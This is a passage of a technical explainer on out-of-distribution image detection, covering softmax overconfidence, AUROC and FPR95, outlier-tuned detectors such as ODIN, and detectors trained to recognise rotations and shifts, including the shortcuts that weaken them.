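# Detecting out-of-distribution images by learning to recognise transformations, and choosing the transformations from in-domain data alone

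## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs to a machine-learning model that come from a different source than its training data. An image classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle can only output one of those ten labels, so it labels a photograph of a house number "ship" or "truck", often with high probability. A detector computes a score for each image, and if the score crosses a threshold, the system flags the image instead of acting on the label. One family of detectors is trained to recognise how an image has been altered, such as by rotation, and uses failure at that task as a sign that the image is out-of-distribution. Mohseni, Vahdat and Yadawa (2021), in *Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, asked how to choose the alterations without examples of the images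 the detector should catch.

### Why a classifier is confident about things it has never seen

A typical image classifier has two parts. The encoder is a large network that turns pixels into features, a list of numbers summarising the image. The head is a small network on top that turns the features into one raw number per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then converts the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities:

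$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{e^{f_1} + \dots + e^{f_K}}$$

Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for a single image is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The loss is computed only on training images, so it does not directly constrain the network's output for other images.

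The exponential in softmax makes high probabilities easy to produce. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 94%. Doubling all three raises it to 99.7%, although this adds no new evidence in any ordinary sense. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%.

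Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a stronger result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. It covers networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear (plus a constant) inside each. If you multiply every pixel of an input by a larger and larger factor, the input eventually stays in one region, where each logit changes along a straight line. The gap between the logit with the steepest line and the others grows without limit, so softmax pushes the probability of its class towards 100%. This holds for almost every starting input, provided no two classes have exactly the same slopes in a region.

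Real pixels have a maximum value, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. Their measurements are more relevant to images. An ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gave its top class a mean probability of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images. The mean was 80.0% on house numbers and 82.5% on smoothed noise, both higher than the 76.4% on photographs from the related CIFAR-100 set.

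With a warning that an input is unfamiliar, a car could rely on other sensors, and a hospital could have a doctor review the scan. Without a warning, a wrong diagnosis looks like any other diagnosis.

### New objects, and familiar objects in fog

In-domain data come from the same distribution as the training images, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. This broad definition covers two kinds of change that a user may want to treat differently. *Semantic shift* means that a new class appears, such as a deer shown to a model trained only on vehicles. *Covariate shift*, as *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines it, means that the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays the same, as when a truck is photographed in fog but its correct label is still "truck".

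Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a familiar class under new conditions, such as the truck in fog. *COOkeD* (2025) counts such an image as in-domain because the classifier should be able to handle it. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should catch this kind of change, called covariate shift, because it can make a network's output unreliable. In line with this view, *DisCoPatch* (2025) includes detecting corrupted versions of in-domain images as a separate task. "Full-spectrum" evaluation, which *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends, counts familiar classes under new conditions as in-domain at test time, so a detector is penalised for flagging them. *OpenEarthSensing* (2025) reports that several types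 of detector performed worse under full-spectrum evaluation on aerial and satellite images.

Whether a detector should flag a truck in fog as out-of-distribution (OOD) probably depends on the classifier. The flag is a false alarm if the classifier still recognises the truck, but useful to the operator if it doesn't. The same detector can look good when such images count as OOD and bad when they don't, or vice versa, so a detection figure means little without knowing which images counted as OOD. The transformation-based detectors were mostly tested on new classes.

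Researchers also grade OOD inputs by difficulty. For a CIFAR-10 model, Mohseni and colleagues use CIFAR-100 as *near-OOD*, which closely resembles the training data, and images of house numbers as *far-OOD*, which hardly resemble it. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues define the terms more precisely in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Near-OOD images look like the training images but differ in meaning, while far-OOD images differ in both look and meaning. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) classifies images as near or far by similarity of meaning alone. Mukhoti and colleagues object that there is no measure of nearness that doesn't depend on a particular model. In practice, "near" and "far" are mostly conventions about which pairs of image sets to test.

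### What the model learns from

Three training settings recur in this literature, and results from one do not carry over to another.

In the *labelled* setting, the model trains on images from many classes with their labels, and the detector can use the classifier's output. In the *unlabelled* setting, the model trains on the same images without labels. In the *one-class* setting, all training images belong to a single class. For example, an experiment might train on CIFAR-10 cats and treat the other nine classes as OOD, then repeat this for each class and average the results. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, point out that this test is hard because the outliers come from the same collection as the training images and are similar to them. Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard (2022), in *Self-Supervised Anomaly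 Detection*, use "OOD detection" only for the labelled case and call the one-class problem anomaly detection, but note that other work uses the terms interchangeably.

When images have no class names, a network can instead learn a *pretext task*, a training task whose labels come from the data itself. For example, a program can rotate each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train the network to predict the rotation. The applied rotation is the label, so no person needs to label anything. The task has its own head and can use the same softmax and cross-entropy as before. Labelled training can also include pretext tasks, with an extra head on the shared encoder.

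Five image sets turn up again and again:

- **CIFAR-10**: 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes from airplane to truck.
- **CIFAR-100**: the same number and size of images, in 100 classes.
- **ImageNet-30**: thirty classes that Hendrycks and colleagues selected from the large ImageNet collection, with 39,000 training and 3,000 test images.
- **SVHN**: house numbers from Google Street View.
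- **Places365**: photographs of places, made for scene recognition.

The last two serve here only as OOD test data, while each CIFAR set can be in-domain in one experiment and OOD in another.

### Two scores that come free with a classifier

The simplest detection score is the *maximum softmax probability*, the largest of the $p_k$. A low value suggests an OOD input. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in the paper that, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), coined the term "out-of-distribution detection".

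The top probability can be used for detection despite the 91% on noise, because a detector only needs OOD images to score lower than in-domain ones, and they usually do. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Hendrycks and Gimpel trained gave outliers a mean top probability of 74%. These probabilities were useless for judging how likely the label was to be right, but they still separated outliers from CIFAR-10 images well.

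Maximum softmax probability can mislead when many classes overlap, because an in-distribution image may split its probability among several similar classes and so look out-of-distribution. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) recommends using the largest logit instead for large-scale problems. Still, maximum softmax probability did relatively well in the tests of *OpenEarthSensing* among methods that work on an already trained classifier.

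The second score uses all the probabilities. Let $U$ be the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $K$ classes $1/K$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from $U$ to the prediction $p$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}[U \,\|\, p] = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k$$

The divergence is zero when the classifier spreads its probability evenly across the classes, and it grows as the prediction becomes more uneven. A low divergence therefore suggests that an image is OOD, so the sign has to be flipped if higher scores are meant to indicate OOD images.

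The two scores can disagree. For example, the made-up predictions (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) and (0.80, 0.19, 0.01) have the same maximum, but their divergences are 0.51 and 1.06, because the logarithm reacts strongly to the tiny third probability. The difference seems to matter little on real benchmarks, since Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two scores performed similarly. They chose the divergence partly because it combined well with a score from rotation prediction, and Mohseni and colleagues use it too.

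### AUROC, worked by hand

Flagging outliers from a score requires a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how harmful a missed outlier is compared with a false alarm. Papers mostly avoid the choice by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of outliers caught against the share of in-domain images wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more outlier-like score than a random in-domain input. Random scoring gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

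Here are five invented suspicion scores. Three in-domain images have 0.10, 0.25 and 0.60; two OOD images have 0.40 and 0.90. Compare every OOD image with every in-domain image:

| | In-domain 0.10 | In-domain 0.25 | In-domain 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OOD 0.40** | OOD higher | OOD higher | OOD lower |
| **OOD 0.90** | OOD higher | OOD higher | OOD higher |

The OOD image has the higher score in five of six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83.3%. A tie would count as half a pair. Only the order of the scores matters, so squaring all five would leave the AUROC unchanged.

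An AUROC of 83% falls in the 80% to 90% range that Hendrycks and Gimpel label "good" on a scale they call debatable. A detector in that range can still accept most out-of-distribution images. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier of Hein and colleagues had an AUROC of 85.0% against house numbers, but with the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it also accepted 78.3% of the house numbers. That 78.3% is its FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, which often makes a detector look worse than its AUROC does.

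AUROC also does not depend on how rare outliers are. If one image in a thousand is OOD and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the operator gets about fifty false alarms for each real outlier, whatever the AUROC.

Mukhoti and colleagues cite a Vision Transformer, a larger and more modern kind of network, that scores about 96% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and over 99.5% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, which leaves little room for improvement. Differences of a point or two between older, smaller networks on these pairs are therefore useful for comparing training methods, but are little guide to the best detection achievable.

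### What "without OOD data" rules out

All these experiments need OOD images for the final test. It matters whether such images also helped to build the detector, which can happen in more than one way.

The most direct approach is to tune the detector on the target outliers. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which improves the maximum softmax probability by dividing the logits by a constant, the temperature, before softmax and shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. The shift tends to raise the scores of in-domain images more, which widens the gap between in-domain and OOD scores. For each OOD test set, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images, tried ten temperatures and 21 shift sizes, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 on those images.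 They then reported results on the rest of the same set. With CIFAR-10 as the in-domain data and crops from a small version of ImageNet as the outliers, FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3%.

The *Mahalanobis detector*, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018), uses the network's features instead. It computes the centre of each training class and measures how far a new image lies from the nearest centre, allowing for how much the features normally vary in each direction. It does this at several layers and takes a weighted sum of the results, with the weights fitted on validation samples. Mohseni and colleagues group it with ODIN because the validation samples normally include outliers.

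The objection to both is simple: a hospital or a carmaker does not have next year's surprises in a folder. Lee and colleagues themselves call ODIN's tuning "often impossible", and say that their own method keeps its performance when tuned on in-domain data only. Liang and colleagues have a reply, namely that the choice of tuning outliers appears to be unimportant. If so, any handy set would do. But *Generalized ODIN* (2020) notes that the original procedure repeats the search for every test set and ends up with a different nudge size for each, which no deployed system could do. (It proposes a version that needs no outliers.)

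A comparison by Mohseni and colleagues gives some idea of how much detectors gain from being tuned separately for each OOD set. They tested CIFAR-10 detectors on six OOD sets separately and then on an equal mixture of the six. ODIN's AUROC fell from an average of 91.2% on the separate sets to 88.1% on the mixture, and Mahalanobis's fell from 95.4% to 92.2%. The AUROC on an equal mixture is the average of the separate AUROCs, so the two figures should agree for a detector with fixed settings, apart from sampling noise. For the other six methods, they did agree to within a point. The drop of three points is therefore probably due to losing the separate tuning, though the evidence is a single table from researchers proposing a rival method.

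*Outlier exposure* trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly across the classes on a large stand-in collection of outliers, in the hope that it will do the same on other kinds of outliers. In the same comparison, it had the highest average, 96.2%, against 95.7% for the method Mohseni and colleagues propose, and its score did not drop on the mixture.

A suitable stand-in may not exist. Huge public collections are available for everyday photographs, but *Visual Anomaly Detection for Images* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) notes that abnormal images of industrial parts or medical scans are often rare and hard to collect, and vary in shape, colour and size without any stable pattern. Even a large collection may not produce a good detector. Hendrycks and colleagues trained one-class detectors to tell their class from such a collection. The average AUROC was 87.3% on CIFAR-10 classes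 but only 56.1% on ImageNet-30 classes, barely above chance, even though the stand-in for ImageNet-30 came from the wider ImageNet collection.

OOD data can also influence a detector through the researcher's choices. A researcher who tries several pretext tasks and publishes the one that detects the most test outliers has used those outliers, even if the model never trained on them. Mohseni and colleagues count hand-picked pretext tasks as a mild dependency of this kind.

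## Training a network to name the transformation

Rotation prediction began as a way to learn image features without labels. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis trained networks on the four-way rotation task described above, then reused the features for ordinary classification (*Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, 2018). Golan and El-Yaniv trained a network on a similar task with many more possible answers and used its outputs directly to detect outliers (*Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, 2018). They worked mainly in the one-class setting, where a class head would have nothing to learn.

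### Building the training set

Let $S$ be the training images of one class and $\mathcal{T} = \{T_0, \dots, T_{k-1}\}$ the transformations, where $T_0$ leaves an image as it is. A program applies every transformation to every image and records which one it used:

$$S_{\mathcal{T}} = \{(T_j(x),\, j) : x \in S,\ T_j \in \mathcal{T}\}$$

The transformed images form an ordinary labelled data set with $k$ classes, so a classifier with $k$ outputs can train on them using softmax and cross-entropy. With 72 transformations, the 5,000 training photographs of dogs in CIFAR-10 become 360,000 labelled images. All of them show dogs, and each label identifies only the transformation.

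The 72 transformations of Golan and El-Yaniv are all the combinations of three operations, applied in this order:

- **Flip**: mirror the image left to right, or don't (2 options).
- **Shift**: move the image by a quarter of its height up, down or not at all, and by a quarter of its width left, right or not at all (9 options). Reflected pixels fill the gap at the edge.
- **Rotation**: turn the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees (4 options).

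Early on they also tried Gaussian blur, sharpening and gamma correction, which changes the brightness curve. They dropped all three because performance got worse, and suspected that such operations erase important features of the image. If they judged performance by how well the detector caught outliers, their choice of transformations depended mildly on OOD data, as Mohseni and colleagues say of hand-picked pretext tasks.

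### Scoring a new image

To score a new image, the program applies all $k$ transformations to it and runs the network on each result, which gives $k$ softmax vectors of $k$ probabilities each. With $k = 72$, this takes 72 times as much computation as a single pass through the network.

The program knows which transformation it applied, so it knows the right answer even for an image of something the network has never seen. A class head has no such answer key at test time. The simpler of the two scores that Golan and El-Yaniv describe is the average probability the network gives to the right answer:

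$$\hat{n}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \big[\mathbf{y}(T_j(x))\big]_j$$

Here $\mathbf{y}(T_j(x))$ is the softmax vector for the image under transformation $j$, and the subscript $j$ picks out the probability of that transformation. Higher means more familiar. Here are invented probabilities for a network trained on dogs, with four rotations as the only transformations:

| Rotation applied | Dog: probability of that rotation | Frog: probability of that rotation |
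|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| 90° | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 180° | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| 270° | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| **Average** | **0.92** | **0.35** |

A network that spread its probability evenly over the four rotations would score 0.25. The frog image scores a little higher, perhaps because the grass at the bottom indicates which way is up. Any threshold between 0.35 and 0.92 separates the two images.

The main score uses the whole softmax vector. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over lists of positive numbers that add up to 1, such as softmax vectors, and a list of $k$ positive parameters $\alpha$ sets its shape. Golan and El-Yaniv fit one such distribution for each transformation. For transformation $i$, they run every training image through $T_i$ and then through the network, and estimate the $\alpha_i$ that makes the resulting softmax vectors most likely. So $\alpha_i$ describes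 what the network's output usually looks like when a familiar image has undergone $T_i$. The score of a new image adds up the log-likelihoods of its $k$ vectors, as if they were independent, an assumption the two researchers call "typically incorrect". After dropping terms that are the same for every image, it becomes

$$n(x) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} (a_{ij} - 1)\,\log q_{ij}(x)$$

where $a_{ij}$ is entry $j$ of the estimated $\alpha_i$, and $q_{ij}(x)$ is the probability the network gives to transformation $j$ when the program has applied transformation $i$. Suppose the estimate for the 90-degree rotation is (0.3, 8, 0.3, 0.3). The weights are then (−0.7, 7, −0.7, −0.7). A confident, correct output of (0.02, 0.94, 0.02, 0.02) contributes 7.8 to the score, and a hesitant one of (0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2) contributes −3.0.

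The two scores differ when the network regularly confuses two transformations on familiar images. The Dirichlet fit gives both entries large parameters, so a split between them counts as normal, while the average probability goes down. This difference seems to matter little in practice, since Golan and El-Yaniv report that the average probability did only slightly worse.

### One class against the rest

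Golan and El-Yaniv ran the usual one-class test, with each class in turn as the training data, and compared their method with six detectors of the time. Two are one-class support vector machines, which draw a boundary around the training data, and Deep SVDD trains a network towards a similar goal. DSEBM and DAGMM estimate how likely an image is under the training distribution. ADGAN measures how closely an image generator trained on the class can reproduce the new image. These are the average AUROCs, in percent:

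| Method | CIFAR-10 | CatsVsDogs |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, raw pixels | 62.0 | 51.7 |
| Support vector machine, learned features | 62.4 | 52.5 |
| Deep SVDD | 64.8 | – |
| DSEBM | 60.9 | 51.6 |
| DAGMM | 53.1 | 47.7 |
| ADGAN | 55.3 | 49.4 |
| 72 transformations | 86.0 | 88.8 |

Golan and El-Yaniv report a 32% relative improvement over the best baseline on CIFAR-10, which is a gain of 21 AUROC points. That gain is still large, and they gave the support vector machines an unfair advantage by choosing the settings that worked best on the test outliers. On CatsVsDogs, whose photographs are larger (64 by 64 pixels), the older detectors performed close to chance.

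Results varied widely between classes. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 95.7% for automobiles and 95.5% for horses, but 72.4% for cats and 74.7% for airplanes, where a support vector machine did as well. Golan and El-Yaniv also ran a harder test on CIFAR-100, treating each of its 20 groups of classes as one "normal" class, which might cover several kinds of insect. The average AUROC fell to 78.7%. On the group of non-insect invertebrates, the network scored 58.0% and a support vector machine on raw pixels scored 65.0%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, the network beat the raw-pixel support vector machine by less than a point (93.5% against 92.8%).

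In the labelled setting, the network had one head for the ten CIFAR-10 classes and another for the transformations. The class head was used only in training, and the detection score came from the transformation head. With a shrunken version of ImageNet as the out-of-distribution data, AUROC was 95.7%, compared with 92.1% for ODIN, which needs outliers for tuning.

### A rotation head beside the class head

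Hendrycks and colleagues developed the two-headed design further and, by their own account, were the first to connect Golan and El-Yaniv's method to self-supervised learning. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a second head that takes the same features and outputs probabilities for the four rotations. If $R_r(x)$ is image $x$ rotated by $r$, the loss for an image with class label $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{r} \log p_{\text{rot}}(r \mid R_r(x))$$

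with $r$ running over 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The class label enters only the left-hand term, and the rotation head enters only the right-hand one, but both shape the shared encoder.

At test time they combine the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the previous section with the average rotation loss. Written so that higher means more suspicious, the score is

$$s(x) = -\,\mathrm{KL}[U \,\|\, p(y \mid x)] \;-\; \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r} \log p_{\text{rot}}(r \mid R_r(x))$$

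Hendrycks and colleagues print the divergence with a plus sign, which is probably a slip. The divergence tends to be high for familiar images and the rotation loss high for unfamiliar ones, so adding them would make them partly cancel. With the invented probabilities above, the average rotation loss is 0.08 for the dog and 1.15 for the frog. If a class head labelled both pictures with equal confidence, the rotation term alone would separate them.

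They compared this detector with the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier, on eight OOD sets. Average AUROC rose from 91.4% to 96.2%. Three of the eight sets are computer-generated noise or blobs. These are the five photographic ones, where LSUN is a set of scene photographs:

| OOD set | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, with rotation | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
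| Textures | 87.9 | 97.4 | 45.4 | 8.9 |
| SVHN | 91.9 | 98.9 | 25.7 | 2.7 |
| LSUN | 88.5 | 93.2 | 39.5 | 28.7 |
| Places365 | 87.7 | 92.2 | 46.0 | 38.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.2 | 90.9 | 45.9 | 44.9 |

In Hendrycks and colleagues' labelled experiments, rotation prediction helped least on CIFAR-100, the standard near-OOD set, where FPR95 hardly changed. This doesn't support their claim that rotation prediction is especially useful for difficult, near-distribution outliers. Their one-class results fit the claim better.

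### Separate heads for rotation and translation

For the one-class case, Hendrycks and colleagues rotate each image by one of the four angles and shift it 8 pixels up, down or not at all, and 8 pixels left, right or not at all. Golan and El-Yaniv used the same shift, which is a quarter of the width of a CIFAR image. The network has separate heads for the rotation (four outputs), the vertical shift (three) and the horizontal shift (three), rather than one output for each of the 36 combinations. The score is the sum of the probabilities that the heads give to the right answers over all 36 versions of the image. Its maximum is 108, and heads that spread their probability evenly would score 33. Hendrycks and colleagues call this sum an anomaly score, though it's higher for familiar images. *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives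 a cleaner version, in which the sum of the negative log-probabilities is both the training loss and the detection score.

Golan and El-Yaniv trained the network to predict whether an image had been mirrored. Hendrycks and colleagues instead mirrored images at random during training but did not train the network to detect it, so the network learned to ignore mirroring.

On CIFAR-10 the three-headed network averaged 90.1%. Rotation prediction alone, with the same encoder and training settings, averaged 83.3%, so also predicting the shifts added almost seven points. The improvement over Golan and El-Yaniv is harder to interpret, because Hendrycks and colleagues list the earlier method at 82.3%, while the original paper reported 86.0%. They also used a deeper encoder than Golan and El-Yaniv did on CIFAR-10, and Golan and El-Yaniv mention in a footnote that a larger network improved their own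 results.

ImageNet-30 has bigger and more varied photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues added components to rotation prediction one by one, including self-attention, a mechanism that lets the network compare distant regions of an image, and a further task of predicting whether the image had been resized. The figures are averages over 30 one-class detectors:

| Training task and network | AUROC (%) |
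|---|---|
| Rotation | 65.3 |
| Rotation, translation | 77.9 |
| Rotation, self-attention | 81.6 |
| Rotation, translation, self-attention | 84.8 |
| Rotation, translation, self-attention, resizing | 85.7 |

Adding translation raised the AUROC by 12.6 points for the plain network but only 3.2 for the one with self-attention. A better encoder can therefore probably provide part of what translation adds, such as attention to where things are in the picture. Replacing the encoder with a wide reversible network raised the AUROC from 65.3% to 77.5%, about as much as adding translation did for the plain network. Resizing added less than a point and may have contributed nothing, since the results have no error bars.

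### Why failing at the task should mark an outlier

The case for these detectors rests on three premises:

- To name the transformation, the network needs features of the training objects, for instance where a dog's head is in relation to its legs.
- Those features are of little use on unfamiliar objects.
- When the features fail, the network gives the right transformation a low probability.

Golan and El-Yaniv present their version of the argument as intuition and speculation, and leave a theory of it to future work. A NeurIPS reviewer of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper still couldn't see, after their reply, why predicting rotations should help with uncertainty, and wanted to know whether other self-supervised tasks would help too. In *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Visual Anomaly Detection*, Ali, Khan and Kyung (2020) compared rotation with five other tasks for one-class detection,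 including solving jigsaw puzzles, colouring grey images and filling in missing regions. Rotation had the highest average on a 20-class subset of ImageNet, but jigsaw puzzles did better on Fashion-MNIST. Ali and colleagues explain the ImageNet result by saying that a network can't predict rotation without modelling shape, which may be true, but their comparison doesn't test it.

The best-supported premise is that the task needs object features. Gidaris and colleagues call it "essentially impossible" to recognise rotations without first learning to recognise objects and their parts. They trained a network to recognise rotations of CIFAR-10 images, froze its first two blocks of layers, and trained one further block with class labels. The resulting classifier reached 91.2% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same network trained entirely with labels and 72.5% when the frozen blocks had random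 weights. Maps of where the network is most active also highlight eyes, noses, tails and heads.

The class information is mostly in the middle of the network. In a rotation network with four blocks, a classifier using features from the second block labelled 89.1% of images correctly, while one using the fourth block managed 61.7%. Gidaris and colleagues assume that the late layers specialise in rotation. The detection score comes from the end of the network, so the class information in the middle layers is only indirect evidence about the score.

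In a small experiment to examine the score, Golan and El-Yaniv trained a network on transformed images of the handwritten digit 3, then changed the pixels of a picture of a 0 step by step to raise its score. After 200 steps, the 0 looked like a 3. Pictures that already showed a 3 hardly changed. The experiment used only simple digits, and the paper shows only a few pictures.

### Shortcuts that bypass the object

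A network may learn to name the transformation from a cue that is easier to use than the object itself. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. Shortcuts are bad for detection because a cue that reveals the transformation in every image also reveals it in outliers, which then score like familiar images.

Networks were finding shortcuts in such tasks before rotation prediction was introduced. *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015) introduced the task of predicting where one patch of a photograph lies relative to another. The designers left a gap between patches because lines running from one into the next would have made the task too easy. The network still found a shortcut. A camera lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, and the network could use the resulting colour fringes to infer a patch's position relative to the lens.

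A planted shortcut can make the features a network learns much less useful for classification. In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) drew a small arrow in the corner of each CIFAR-10 image before rotating it, so the network could identify the rotation from the arrow. They then measured how well a simple classifier could use the network's features to distinguish the ten classes, where chance accuracy is 10%. The arrow reduced accuracy from 81.8% to 17.8%, and slightly shifting the colour channels instead, to imitate a lens error, reduced it to 19.3%.

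Minderer and colleagues also trained a second network to alter images slightly so as to make the rotation task harder, which reveals the cues that the first network depends on. On CIFAR-10, the second network removed the planted shortcuts and restored accuracy to 73–77%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, it hid watermarks and text, but also animals' heads and feet. Training on the altered images raised classification accuracy from 46.6% to 48.6%. Natural shortcuts therefore seem to harm rotation features slightly on a curated collection, but far less than a planted arrow in the corner does. The harm is greater on video frames, probably because of overlaid text and the black bars that fit a film to the screen.

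Some transformations are more prone to shortcuts than others. Gidaris and colleagues point out that rotating an image by 90 degrees only rearranges its pixels, which leaves no trace, whereas resizing leaves artefacts that a network can easily detect. The network may therefore have solved the resizing task on ImageNet-30 by detecting artefacts, which could explain why the task added so little. Mirroring also only rearranges pixels, but *Visual Chirality* (2020) shows that processing in the camera and JPEG compression leave faint traces that let a network tell whether an image was mirrored. Rotation would turn these traces too, so it may not be as free of shortcuts as Gidaris and colleagues suggest.

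Shifting looks the most vulnerable to shortcuts. When Golan and El-Yaniv shift an image by a quarter of its width, they fill the gap with a mirror image of the adjacent strip. A network could learn to find the line of symmetry and ignore the object in the image. Their results don't show whether this happens. The ablation by Hendrycks and colleagues is mildly reassuring, because translation added 12.6 points on ImageNet-30, which would be unlikely if the network could name the shifts equally well on all images.

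*Steering Self-Supervised Feature Learning Beyond Local Pixel Statistics* (2020) offers a remedy for some artefacts. It trains a network to tell apart several transformations, one of which repaints part of the image with another network. To keep the classifier from relying only on traces of the repainting, half of the "untransformed" examples also contain a patch that has been through the repainting network. A shifting task could similarly give unshifted images a reflected border too. However, all this evidence on shortcuts concerns features for classification, and applying it to outlier detection is an inference.

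### Unfamiliar objects with an obvious top and bottom

Rotation prediction works because people mostly photograph things the right way up. But this is true of unfamiliar things as well. A network trained on cars has learned that wheels go at the bottom and sky at the top, and both rules work for trucks. (Round or symmetric objects and plain textures cause a different problem, because they have no right way up to find. *Discriminative Multi-level Reconstruction under Compact Latent Space for One-Class Novelty Detection* (2020) claims a proof that rotation-based detectors fail completely if the training data look the same under rotation and translation.)

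Gidaris and colleagues recommend rotation prediction because its features carry over to other data sets and tasks, whereas outlier detection needs features that do not. Two differences partly reconcile these positions. Tests of transfer train a new classifier on top of the features, while the detector uses the original rotation head unchanged. A network trained on 5,000 dog images should also have narrower features than one trained on a million assorted photographs. If this is right, detection should get worse as the training data become more varied. The low scores on the mixed groups of CIFAR-100 fit that prediction, and Golan and El-Yaniv attribute them to the diversity within the normal class. But each of those groups has only half as many training images as a CIFAR-10 class, which may also have lowered the scores.

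The labelled results of Hendrycks and colleagues offer a better test. The ordinary classifier had about equal room for improvement on Textures, Places365 and CIFAR-100, with AUROCs between 87% and 88%. Adding rotation prediction raised the AUROC by 9.5 points on Textures, 4.5 on Places365 and 3.7 on CIFAR-100. Close-ups of a texture often have no right way up, whereas places have sky or ceiling above and ground below, and CIFAR-100 shows animals and vehicles much like those in CIFAR-10. One would expect this order if the rotation head can still recognise rotations in outliers that resemble the training data. House numbers also have an obvious top and bottom, yet the rotation detector reached 98.9% on them. Digits have little in common with animals and vehicles, so an upright position seems to help an outlier escape detection only if the network can recognise that position from features it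 already has.

New dog breeds are an extreme case, because they stand on their feet just like the breeds in the training set. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) held out one breed at a time as the anomaly and compared a plain classifier with one that also learned to predict rotation. With maximum softmax probability as the score, rotation training improved the results for four of the seven breeds and worsened them for three. With ODIN, it improved three and worsened four. Most of the changes were within or close to the margin of error. Both scores use only the class head's output, so the experiment shows that rotation training did little for the class head here. It did not test a rotation score, but there is little reason to expect that one would have caught the new breeds.

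### Confident answers on unfamiliar images

As the previous section described, a network can assign a probability near 100% to images far from its training data. This does less damage than one might expect to a detector that relies on low confidence, because the correct transformation is known for each image and the network's answer can be checked against it.

Suppose the network's features fail so badly that it outputs the same probabilities $(q_0, q_1, q_2, q_3)$ whichever way up the image is. The average probability of the right rotation is then

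$$\frac{q_0 + q_1 + q_2 + q_3}{4} = \frac{1}{4}$$

because the four add up to 1. A network that answers "0 degrees" with 97% confidence every time scores exactly as low as one that spreads its probability evenly. With the logarithmic score of Hendrycks and colleagues it looks even more suspicious. If the other three rotations get 1% each, the average loss is 3.46, compared with 1.39 for an even spread. So the premise can be weaker than the usual phrase "low confidence" suggests. The network may be as confident as it likes on an outlier, as long as it's often wrong.

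Overconfidence makes an outlier harder to detect when a weak cue happens to suggest the correct rotation. If a bright strip along one edge is slightly more likely to be sky, a well-calibrated network might give the correct rotation a probability of 60%. An overconfident network gives it 99%, so the outlier's score is indistinguishable from that of a dog image.

Hendrycks and colleagues ran a relevant experiment for a different purpose. They added outlier exposure to their three-headed CIFAR-10 detector, training the heads to spread their probabilities evenly on transformed images from a large outside collection. Average AUROC rose from 90.1% to 95.6%, with increases from 77.5% to 90.4% for airplanes and from 80.9% to 88.1% for cats. The most likely explanation is that the heads had been naming the transformations of many outliers correctly and with high probability, and that training on other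 outliers lowered those probabilities. The extra images may also have improved the features in general. To tell, one would need to compare the heads' probabilities on outliers before and after the change. Either way, training on in-domain images alone does not directly train the heads to be unsure about other images.

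## Why detection depends on which transformations are used

A network can learn to treat an altered copy of a training image like the original, for instance after a small crop. The alteration is then called an *invariance augmentation*. If the network instead learns to tell the copy from the original, as the rotation and translation heads do, the alteration is called a *shifting transformation*. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "shifting transformation" and treats the shifted copy as a stand-in for an OOD image.

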